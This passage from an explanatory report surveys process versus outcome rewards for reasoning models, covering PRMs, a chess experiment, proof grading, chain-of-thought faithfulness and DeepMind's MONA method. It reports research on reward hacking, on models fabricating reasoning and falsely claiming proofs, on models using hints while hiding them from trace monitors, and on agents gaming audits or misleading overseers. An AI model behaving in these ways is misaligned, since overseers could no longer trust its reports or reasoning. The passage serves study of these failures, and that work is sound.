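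To see how much this matters, the researchers trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels. They tested them on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first mistake in a solution or mark the solution correct. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, and a model that approves every solution gets zero. They also had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions to problems from seven other maths and science tests.

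| Source of the step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding mistakes (ProcessBench F1) | Right answers when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A larger language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (OpenAI's PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on sampled continuations was the worst of the three at finding mistakes but the best at choosing right answers, although majority voting chose better than all three, with 66.2%. When only answers count, a PRM gets no credit for rejecting a right answer reached through flawed reasoning, and may lose a point. Developers who judge PRMs by how well they choose answers may therefore end up with models that check answers rather than reasoning. Four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

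The difference was even larger for solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. The model trained on human labels found the mistake in 38% of them. The same model found it in only 4% when trained on an older public collection of sampled labels.

Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions where the continuations and the larger language model agreed on the location of the first mistake. About 40% of solutions passed. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the filtered labels scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose right answers 67.6% of the time, slightly more often than majority voting. However, the larger model reads the steps, so this method no longer relies on outcomes alone.

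Formal proof software can also produce step labels, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Those labels don't depend on the final answer, but they are available only for reasoning that can be written in a formal language.

### How much an outcome can teach

Step feedback gives more information about each attempt than outcome feedback, but *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes takes only a limited amount of extra data.

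The analysis covers a learner with a fixed collection of *n* past attempts, each with *H* steps. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. It estimates a reward for each kind of step, choosing the estimates whose sums over each attempt best match the recorded totals. It can then use these estimates to predict how well a new policy, or way of choosing steps, would do.

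Let J(π) be the true average reward of a new policy π, and Ĵ(π) the learner's prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) ÷ n)

Here *N* is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, which must include the true one. *C* measures how well the past attempts cover what the new policy would do. For each situation and step, it compares how often the two policies get there:

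C = largest value of (chance under the new policy ÷ chance under the old policy)

If the new policy takes a particular step in 20% of attempts and the old one took it in 2%, the ratio for that step is 10. If the old policy never took it, *C* is infinite and the bound is useless.

To reduce the error to ε, the learner needs about H³ × C × log(N/δ) ÷ ε² attempts. Even with step rewards, learning can require about C ÷ ε² attempts. So learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor could still be large, since H³ is 1,000 for a ten-step problem, but the theorem rules out a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

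The main difficulty in the proof is that the learner might give one step too much credit and another too little and still get the total right. But suppose openings A and B both lead to the same position, from which attempts continue with X or Y. Comparing the totals for A–X and B–X shows how much better A is than B, and comparing A–X with A–Y shows how much better X is than Y. For all the totals to be right, the errors would have to cancel in every combination of opening and ending.

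Language models don't fit this picture well. For a model that writes one word at a time, the position includes all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same position. Jia and colleagues noted that *C* then has to cover whole attempts. In an invented example, a model makes 20 choices between two words. The old policy picks each word half the time, and the new one always picks the first. The ratio is 2 for each choice, but 2²⁰, or more than a million, for the whole text. The bound is therefore of little practical use for long reasoning traces. Step feedback faces the same coverage problem, so this doesn't make outcome feedback worse by comparison.

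The theorem also assumes data collected in advance, whereas R1-Zero learned from its own new attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) covers learners that have to explore. It constructs two-step problems in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more attempts than step feedback as the reward function becomes more complex. It also proves that outcome feedback is enough for efficient learning under other conditions. So theory doesn't settle which kind of feedback would be better for training a particular language model.

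Both results concern how to maximise a reward, not how to assure that the reasoning is sound. If the reward depends only on right answers, a policy that reaches them through bad reasoning receives the same reward as one that reaches the same answers through good reasoning. A developer could instead reward every sound step, but then someone would need to check the steps.

### Rewarding progress

Jia and colleagues also showed that developers can safely use sampled continuations in training if they reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success, rather than for the chance itself.

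Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem. A good first step raises the chance to 75%, a mistake lowers it to 20%, and a wrong final answer takes it to 0. If each reward is the change in that chance, the rewards are +0.25, −0.55 and −0.20. They add up to −0.50, which is the final result, 0, minus the starting chance, 0.50. The starting chance is the same for every attempt at that problem, so maximising the total is the same as maximising the chance of a right answer.

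If the developer rewarded the chance of success itself, a model could earn 0.75 repeatedly by adding harmless steps that kept the chance at 75%. Rewarding the change in that chance avoids this, since those steps would earn nothing. But a wrong step that makes success more likely would still earn a positive reward.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes

DeepMind had found that an ORM partly learned to judge steps even though it was trained only on final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a training method called TIPS. A model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It is rewarded only for getting that final prediction right, not for its step labels.

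The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. Its ProcessBench score rose from 60.3 to 85.2:

| Model | How it learned to check steps | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No extra training | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled continuations, filtered by a language model | 78.3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | No extra training | 79.3 |
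| GPT-5.4 | No extra training | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 outcome labels | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024 | No extra training | 87.9 |

Two earlier methods that also used only outcome labels scored 45.3 and 41.5, although they had about 60 times as much data and started from a closely related model. The written reasoning seems to explain the gap. When Fan and colleagues trained that related model with TIPS, its score rose by 13.9 points if it reasoned before giving the labels, but only 0.7 if it didn't.

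They explained the result with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning reveals about which steps are right:

information about the steps ≥ uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to prediction errors − uncertainty about the outcome once all the step labels are known

Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before the model reasons about it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the model's final predictions are wrong 10% of the time, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the reasoning, so the reasoning provides at least 0.53 bits of information about whether the solution is right. If knowing which steps are right would still leave 0.10 bits of uncertainty about whether the solution is right, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 − 0.10 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

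This works best when solutions with sound steps, and only those, reach the right answer. If flawed reasoning often reaches the right answer, the last term grows and the guarantee weakens. TIPS is therefore least certain to help with solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, where checking the steps could add most to checking the answer. The overall ProcessBench score doesn't show how well the trained model handles these solutions.

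The method can also fail during training. Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without specialised reasoning training, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspected that it had learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without finding the mistake.

The gains were smaller on tasks where AI agents search for information or use software tools. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail by not looking for enough evidence, even if none of its steps was clearly wrong.

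### Step rewards against answer rewards

TIPS trains a checker, while *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) tests which rewards work best for training a solver. The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and the grade-school word problems from DeepMind's experiments. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing too many steps.

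| Reward | Right answers on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training, answering without written reasoning | 33.1% |
| Answers only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% |
| Half steps, half answers | 57.4% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |

Step rewards outperformed the answer reward by 10 percentage points, but they had an advantage because they used complete worked solutions, while the answer reward used only the final number. The reference solutions also include the calculation that produces the answer, so the step reward partly checked the answer too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extra information helps a weak model, but weak evidence about process reward models (PRMs), which have to judge steps without a reference solution.

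The model trained only on step rewards also didn't reason better overall. On a sample of 45 problems, its traces were logically valid 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the answer-only model and 60% for the model with 90% step rewards. These percentages are uncertain because the sample was small. The model trained only on step rewards often added unnecessary steps or contradicted itself. Rewarding a model for matching individual calculations evidently doesn't ensure that the calculations form a coherent argument.

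### Using step scores when every answer is wrong

Answer rewards work less well on hard problems. If all 16 attempts in a group are wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If *p* is the chance that one attempt is right, the chance that all *G* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^G. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time.

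Agrawal and colleagues found that, before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got every sampled answer wrong on 42% of the problems in the MATH collection and 79% of those in a harder collection. One round of training on final answers reduced these figures by only about two percentage points.

VeriGate uses a process reward model (PRM) only for groups in which every answer is wrong. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone decides the rewards. In all-wrong groups, each step's credit is the sum of its own PRM score and the scores of all later steps. The training program then compares this credit with the average for all the steps in the group.

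In an invented example, two wrong attempts have these step scores:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A: scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Attempt A: credit | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attempt B: scores | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Attempt B: credit | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average credit is 0.73. Training therefore encourages the second step of attempt A and discourages the second step of attempt B, although both attempts failed. With answer rewards alone, the model would have learned nothing from either attempt.

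Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of maths problems. They reported that VeriGate improved average accuracy by about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one. They don't specify in the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative gains. They also reported better reasoning and less exploitation of the PRM than when its scores replaced the answer check.

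They proved that a model can't gain from a trick that raises all the credits in a group by the same amount or multiplies them by the same factor. Other tricks can still work. Because the credits are sums, adding steps that the PRM scores highly raises the credit for all the earlier steps in an attempt. The PRM is also used on the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores were much less reliable at predicting whether an answer was right.

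### Where step rewards help

Step scores are useful for choosing among finished solutions, but a specially trained PRM may no longer add much. In Fan and colleagues' tests, majority voting among eight solutions gave the right answer 67.8% of the time. Using Qwen3-4B-Thinking to check the solutions raised this to 72.8% without special training and 73.3% after TIPS training. TIPS had greatly improved the model's ability to find mistakes, but it barely improved its choice of answers. An ordinary reasoning model may therefore be enough for someone who only needs right answers. TIPS would be much more useful to someone who needs to know where a solution went wrong.

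The strongest argument for step rewards in training is that they can credit partial progress on problems the model almost never solves. VeriGate uses the process reward model only on those problems, which limits the harm from its mistakes. As the model improves, more groups of attempts will contain a right answer, and the answer check will replace the process reward model for those groups.

Step rewards could be most valuable for tasks with no automatic answer check, such as writing an essay. But sampled continuations can't supply step labels for these tasks, because no program can tell which continuations succeeded. People or other models have to judge the steps, which brings back the problems of cost and exploitation that led DeepSeek to drop PRMs. Zheng and colleagues describe compromises, including a medical reasoning project that began with about 8,000 examples selected by people and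 expanded them automatically.

DeepSeek used human-labelled examples for tasks without a reliable check. It limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to a few hundred rounds because longer training could lead the model to exploit the learned scorer.

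## Whether a correct answer comes from sound reasoning

R1's exam scores did not show what happens to a model's reasoning when only right answers earn rewards. Measuring that requires a task in which a computer can check the steps as reliably as the answer. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses chess because Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human, can judge both a move and most of the reasons for choosing it.

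### How the chess experiment worked

The researchers gave language models chess positions with lists of legal moves and asked for the best move. The positions came from puzzles in which a wrong move badly hurts the player's chances. They had an average of 27 legal moves.

They first taught each model to reason in a fixed format by having it imitate 10,000 traces built from Stockfish's analyses. In this format, the model considers several moves and states for each one:

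- whether it captures a piece, and which one
- whether it gives check or forces checkmate
- how the game would probably continue
- which side would be ahead, measured in pawns
- the player's chance of winning

The model then picks the move with the highest chance of winning. Each claim has a fixed wording, so a simple program can extract it and compare it with the rules of chess or with Stockfish's analysis.

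The researchers compared three versions of each model. The first only imitated the traces. The second imitated them and then went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded its final move according to a separate neural network's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. The third also received rewards for its claims, a method Kim and colleagues call verifiable process supervision.

A claimed chance of winning earned full marks if it was within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and nothing if it was more than 10 points away. Between those limits,

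marks = 1 − (gap − 0.1) ÷ 9.9

If the model claimed 87% and Stockfish's figure was 82%, the claim scored 0.51. The model also earned marks for consistency by choosing the move it had given the highest chance of winning. During training, the program gave more weight to whatever the model still did badly. The model soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight on that skill fell from a seventh of the step reward to a twentieth, while the weight on predicting how the game would continue rose to almost a quarter.

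### Better moves with worse reasons

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Imitation only | Then rewards for answers | Then rewards for answers and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in the claimed chance of winning | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Chose the move it had rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
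| Described captures correctly | 39.9% | 21.5% | 61.5% |
| Identified checks correctly | 65.1% | 93.6% | 98.8% |
| Different moves considered | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Answer rewards more than doubled the share of best moves but made the reasoning worse on every measure here except recognising checks. Adding step rewards kept the accuracy and improved every measure of reasoning. The step rewards added only about 3% to training time because the researchers had run Stockfish on the positions in advance.

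The answer-trained model sometimes made up claims. In one position, it chose a check and claimed a forced checkmate in ten moves, with a chance of winning above 99.99%, but no such checkmate existed.

Some of the apparent decline in accuracy comes from missing claims, because Kim and colleagues counted a missing chance of winning as an error of 100 points. If Qwen3-8B had left out about a fifth of these figures and been just as accurate in the rest, its average error would still have risen from 31 to 45 points. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had an average error of 100 points after answer-only training, which almost certainly means it had stopped giving the figures, but it still chose the best move 54.6% of the time. The average error combines missing reasons with false ones, which are different problems for someone reading the trace.

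Kim and colleagues measured reasoning across all positions, so their averages don't show directly how often the best move came with poor reasoning. But a minimum can be calculated for a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. After answer-only training, it chose the best move in 54.1% of positions, but chose the move it had rated highest in only 31.2%. Even if all of those highest-rated moves were the best ones, that leaves 22.9% of positions where the model chose the best move without having rated it highest, so its own ratings did not support at least 42% of its best moves.

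Even with step rewards, Qwen3-8B's reasoning was far from sound. Its claimed chances of winning were wrong by 22 points on average, and it predicted only 38% of the moves in Stockfish's expected continuations.

The researchers also trained models on answers without the imitation stage, which let them reason in any format. A simple program couldn't extract claims from these traces, so three language models graded them from 1 to 5. The two versions of Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate, but the free-form traces averaged 2.6 and the step-trained version's traces averaged 3.4. This comparison is less convincing because the graders were told to give credit for numerical evaluations and winning chances, which the step-trained model had learned to include.

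### The same test in maths

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the grade-school word problems that DeepMind had used. A program checked the arithmetic in each calculation and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the trace.

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic in the steps | Answer matches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
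| Then rewards for answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then rewards for answers and steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Answer-only training again made the model less consistent. By the same calculation as for the Llama model, at least 14% of all problems had a right answer that didn't match the trace. Arithmetic accuracy improved slightly, but it fell from 66.9% to 61.8% when the researchers used a version of the model without reasoning training.

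The arithmetic check is also much weaker than Stockfish. In the baker's problem, a model might write 48 + 6 = 54 when it should have subtracted the burnt rolls. The sum is correct, so the program would approve the step.

### How far the chess result extends

None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the damage was worse in the smaller ones. After answer-only training, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B almost never chose a move that their own ratings supported. Larger models may be damaged less, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

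The fixed format is another limitation, because the researchers decided in advance what a good chess explanation should contain. A model that reasoned well in some other way would have received no credit for it. That may be acceptable in chess, but listing all the relevant claims would be much harder for a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis.

Most fields also have nothing like Stockfish. To see whether a language model could replace it, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reward traces for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then rated the resulting traces 2.2 out of 5 on average for these qualities, compared with 2.7 for traces from a model that earned no reward for its reasoning. The traces from the model trained with GPT-4o-mini's rewards often read like someone thinking aloud, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini had rewarded this style as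 if it were careful analysis.

So the experiment is strong evidence that step rewards can improve reasoning without reducing accuracy when a program can check the claims exactly, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a judge that can't check them exactly.

### When models wrote poor proofs

Mathematical proofs are harder to grade because the grader has to follow the whole argument. Computers can check proofs written in a formal language, but most contest proofs are in ordinary prose.

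In early 2025, models that rivalled top students in contests with numerical answers were still very bad at proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model tried every problem four times, and two experienced graders marked each solution out of 7. The best model, an updated R1 released that May, averaged 12.6 out of 42, while the original R1 averaged 2.0. Seven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

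The models' responses nearly always included a claim to have solved the problem. The graders noted only two exceptions, both from OpenAI's o3, which wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem.

Some mistakes looked like habits from training on final answers. Models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which can be enough to get a numerical answer but isn't a proof. In one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number met the condition, but then put only 2 in the box that models learn to use for final answers. Petrov and colleagues plausibly blamed the training method, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways, as Kim and colleagues later did.

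Language models were also poor graders. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, while the human graders gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, gave grades closer to the human ones but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on its grader

Developers needed a better grader before they could reward models for sound proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematicians first scored a collection of proofs, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to mostly sound ones and 0 to fundamentally flawed ones. The grader then learned to list a proof's flaws and score the proof. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematician's.

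This reward had the same weakness as any reward for final answers, because the grader could give a bad proof the right score while listing flaws that didn't exist. So the researchers trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw reduced the reward even if the score was right.

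The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from it. Part of the improvement could come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

The researchers then used the grader to train a model that wrote proofs and assessed them. The model's reward was

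0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score depended on whether the model scored its proof correctly and identified the proof's real flaws. A model that wrote a worthless proof received 0 if it rated the proof perfect, and 0.24 if it rated the proof worthless and correctly explained why. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment received 1.

In later rounds, the grader and meta-verifier replaced the mathematicians who had labelled new proofs. If repeated checks found no genuine flaw, the program labelled the proof correct. This saved a lot of expert work, but a flaw that every check missed would train the grader to accept similar flaws.

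For difficult contest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 of its own checks or it ran out of rounds. Human experts graded the best results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human scored 90. The experts' grades are much better evidence that the proofs are sound than the meta-verifier's score of 0.96.

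### Proof-writing in 2026

Models now write contest proofs very well. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform. In July, Huawei and the Chinese social media company RedNote announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores at the IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the best AI systems earned 35 out of 42 the year before.

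In a separate test described in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 also solved all six problems. The graders gave no marks to a proof that lacked an essential step, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the grading.

Research problems were harder. In June, Scientific American reported on a test in which experts graded AI proofs of ten research-level problems. The best model got six or seven right, depending on how strictly the graders treated minor flaws.

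A model that writes good proofs of true statements may still fail to recognise a false one. MathArena's researchers altered results from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4, which had scored 95% on the USAMO, avoided claiming a proof in only 38% of cases. GPT-5.5 managed 72%, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. But contest scores alone would not have revealed the problem, because contestants are rarely asked to prove false statements.

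AI graders have improved too, though the evidence conflicts. On the 2026 USAMO, a jury of three models gave almost the same totals as the people who reviewed its grades. The reviewers may have been inclined to agree with the grades they were checking, much as a second fingerprint examiner may be influenced by the first. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by planting subtle errors in 48 solutions. Two experts gave marks within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

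AI graders can also make the same mistakes as each other. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO. The system's own checks and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32. Both gave too much credit to the same two proofs, which official graders awarded one point each. The overestimate was small, but adding more models didn't remove it.

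### Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

A valid proof establishes its theorem no matter how the model found it. But if someone uses a reasoning trace to learn about the model's method, the trace must also reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose an engineer reads a flawless beam calculation and decides to trust the model with another beam. If the model copied the first answer from a note in the file, she can learn little from the calculation about how the model will do without the note.

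Researchers call a trace faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning the model actually used (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). The model reasons through internal calculations that are hard to interpret, so researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and watching how the model responds.

A trace can mislead its reader in three ways:

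| Failure | Chess example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A step is false | The model says a move captures a bishop, but the square is empty | Compare the claim with the board |
| The steps are true but did not drive the answer | The model rates three moves accurately but would choose the same move whatever the ratings were | Change the ratings and see whether the move changes |
| A reason is missing | The model gives tactical reasons for a move but leaves out that the user recommended it | Remove the recommendation and see whether the move changes |

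A trace is faithful if it shows the reasoning the model relied on, even if that reasoning contains mistakes. Checking every claim with Stockfish would therefore catch false statements, but it would miss a trace of true statements that the model didn't rely on.

### Changing the steps

To test whether a model's reasoning steps drive its answer, researchers can interrupt or reword the trace, or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same after a supposedly essential step changes, the model may not have needed that step. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models.

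Kim and colleagues changed which move had the highest claimed chance of winning in their chess models' traces. The model trained with step rewards then changed its final move in 93.6% of positions, and the model trained only on answers did so in 41.5%. When the researchers replaced the move named in the trace's conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%.

Step rewards therefore seem to have given the written reasoning more effect on the move, as well as making it more accurate. The greater effect isn't surprising, since the reward included marks for following the ratings. The result doesn't show that the trace contained every influence on the move. This kind of test can also be unfair to a good model, which might correct a planted mistake without writing the correction down.

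Another approach is to ask a model contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the reverse. If the model argues convincingly for yes both times, at least one argument must be wrong, and the model may tend to answer yes and then produce reasons.

### Planting a hint

Missing reasons are harder to find because nothing in the trace looks wrong. To test for them, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so the researchers also have to estimate how many answers would have changed to C without the hint.

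If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers, and the model mentions the hint in its reasoning traces for 50 of those 200, its faithfulness score is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers, so there was no influence for the model to disclose.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use to reach an answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Some hints were innocent, while others suggested that the model had obtained the answer improperly. Further training that rewarded correct answers made Claude's reasoning mention the hints more often at first, but the improvement soon stopped.

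Anthropic also trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the experiments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces, so someone reading the traces for signs of cheating would have missed almost all of it.

These results come from tests with simple hints, which let a model copy an answer without writing anything down. A long calculation is harder to do that way. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test in 2025 with hints that took real work to use, the models nearly always showed that work in their traces. A trace may therefore be a good guide to difficult reasoning even if it is a poor guide to small influences on an answer.

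Newer research suggests that a model's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison that found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones but used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that results also depend on where and how researchers present the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the difference between the reasoning trace and the final answer that users see. Someone who reads only the answer's explanation may miss an influence that the model mentioned in its trace.

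### Training for faithful traces

Developers can try to train models to be more faithful, for example by rewarding traces that let someone predict the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that each method improves one measure of faithfulness and may not improve others. For instance, a model that learned to mention professors' opinions might still leave out other influences. Rewarding traces for looking acceptable can also make them less informative.

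*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers run the same tests before and after training to find out whether it has made traces less faithful. In November 2026, no leading developer was publishing a comprehensive set of such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI reported some results but measured faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind didn't report results systematically in its safety reports. Outside researchers had tested 18 leading models, which showed that comparisons across companies were possible.

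## Rewarding approved actions instead of their results

In mathematics, process supervision means scoring the steps of a written solution. AI agents carry out tasks through many actions, such as running programs or sending emails. For them, process supervision means that an overseer, who may be a person or another model, rewards each action for how wise it seems in advance, regardless of what happens later.

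An agent's actions can change the files, people and measurements that will later determine its score, whereas a step in a maths solution can't change the known answer. For example, an agent that writes software might also write the tests for it.

Better performance is another reason for developers to reward individual actions, separate from the safety argument about which strategies an agent will learn. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, explains that a single reward at the end gives sparser and noisier information about each step as tasks get longer.

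### Ought's argument

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the safety argument in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They began with tasks whose results arrive too late or not at all. A developer who wants a model to predict a policy's effects over 30 years can't wait that long for each reward. The developer can much more easily find out whether a video kept people watching or a short conversation persuaded someone. If developers could train only on results, AI would get better at tasks like these much faster than at planning and policy.

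They also assumed that a measured result is only a stand-in for what people want. A weak system may have no better way to raise the measure than to do good work, but a more capable one can look for other ways. If tampering with the measurement is easier for it than doing the work, training will eventually favour tampering.

They concluded that developers should break long tasks into short ones that people understand, and judge each by whether it is the right thing to do. People already trust some work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, not because they had watched very similar telescopes succeed. An AI business adviser could likewise learn to recommend what a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considered sensible beforehand, rather than learn from the profits that followed its advice.

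The lack of results is also a problem for the supervisor, who gets no more feedback on 30-year forecasts than firearms examiners get on their casework. Short tasks help because a supervisor can check whether a medical study was randomised even if nobody can check the final forecast.

Stuhlmüller and Byun accepted that developers could almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system on it. They hoped a process-based system might resist the pressure to do this, because one of its parts would reject changes that made the others harder to understand. A commenter replied that the people maintaining the system would be under strong pressure to improve its results and had no clear reason to keep such a rule.

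### How MONA works

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned a version of this idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want, and it is multi-step when the high reward requires at least two actions.

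In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program credits an action with its own reward and with the later rewards it leads to. If an agent takes action a₁ in situation s₁, then a₂ in s₂ and so on, training tries to maximise the average value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, training chooses each action to maximise only

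rᴵ(s₁, a₁) + rᴬ(s₁, a₁)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training does not account for later rewards, so foresight has to come from the overseer.

Suppose an agent has to correct a company's list of customer addresses. It first picks 100 records for an auditor to check afterwards, and then corrects the list. It could pick the records at random, or pick customers who confirmed their addresses last week. The overseer finds the second choice slightly odd and gives it a lower reward, but the agent will pass the audit easily:

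| First action | Reward for the choice of records | Reward from the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick records at random | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Pick recently confirmed addresses | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning gives choosing the easy records a higher return than choosing random ones, 1.7 against 1.4, although the list is no more accurate. MONA counts only the reward for the selection step, so random records score higher, 0.8 against 0.7. The audit still rewards the agent for correcting addresses, but it no longer rewards the choice of records.

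The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick. If the overseer scored both choices 0.8, MONA would give the agent no incentive to pick the easy records, while ordinary training still would. But if the overseer mistakenly preferred the easy records, MONA would train the agent to pick them.

The example also shows why rewarding each step isn't enough. The overseer already rewards the random records more, but ordinary training adds the audit score, which reverses the preference.

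Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA's objective gives an agent no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current approval, including by misleading the overseer. They also proved that if the approval equals the average future reward an expert would earn after the action, a MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert. It can earn more because it picks the action with the highest approval, while an imitator only copies the expert. This result requires accurate approval, which is the hardest part to provide.

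### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both agents received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier actions. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on tasks with only two steps.

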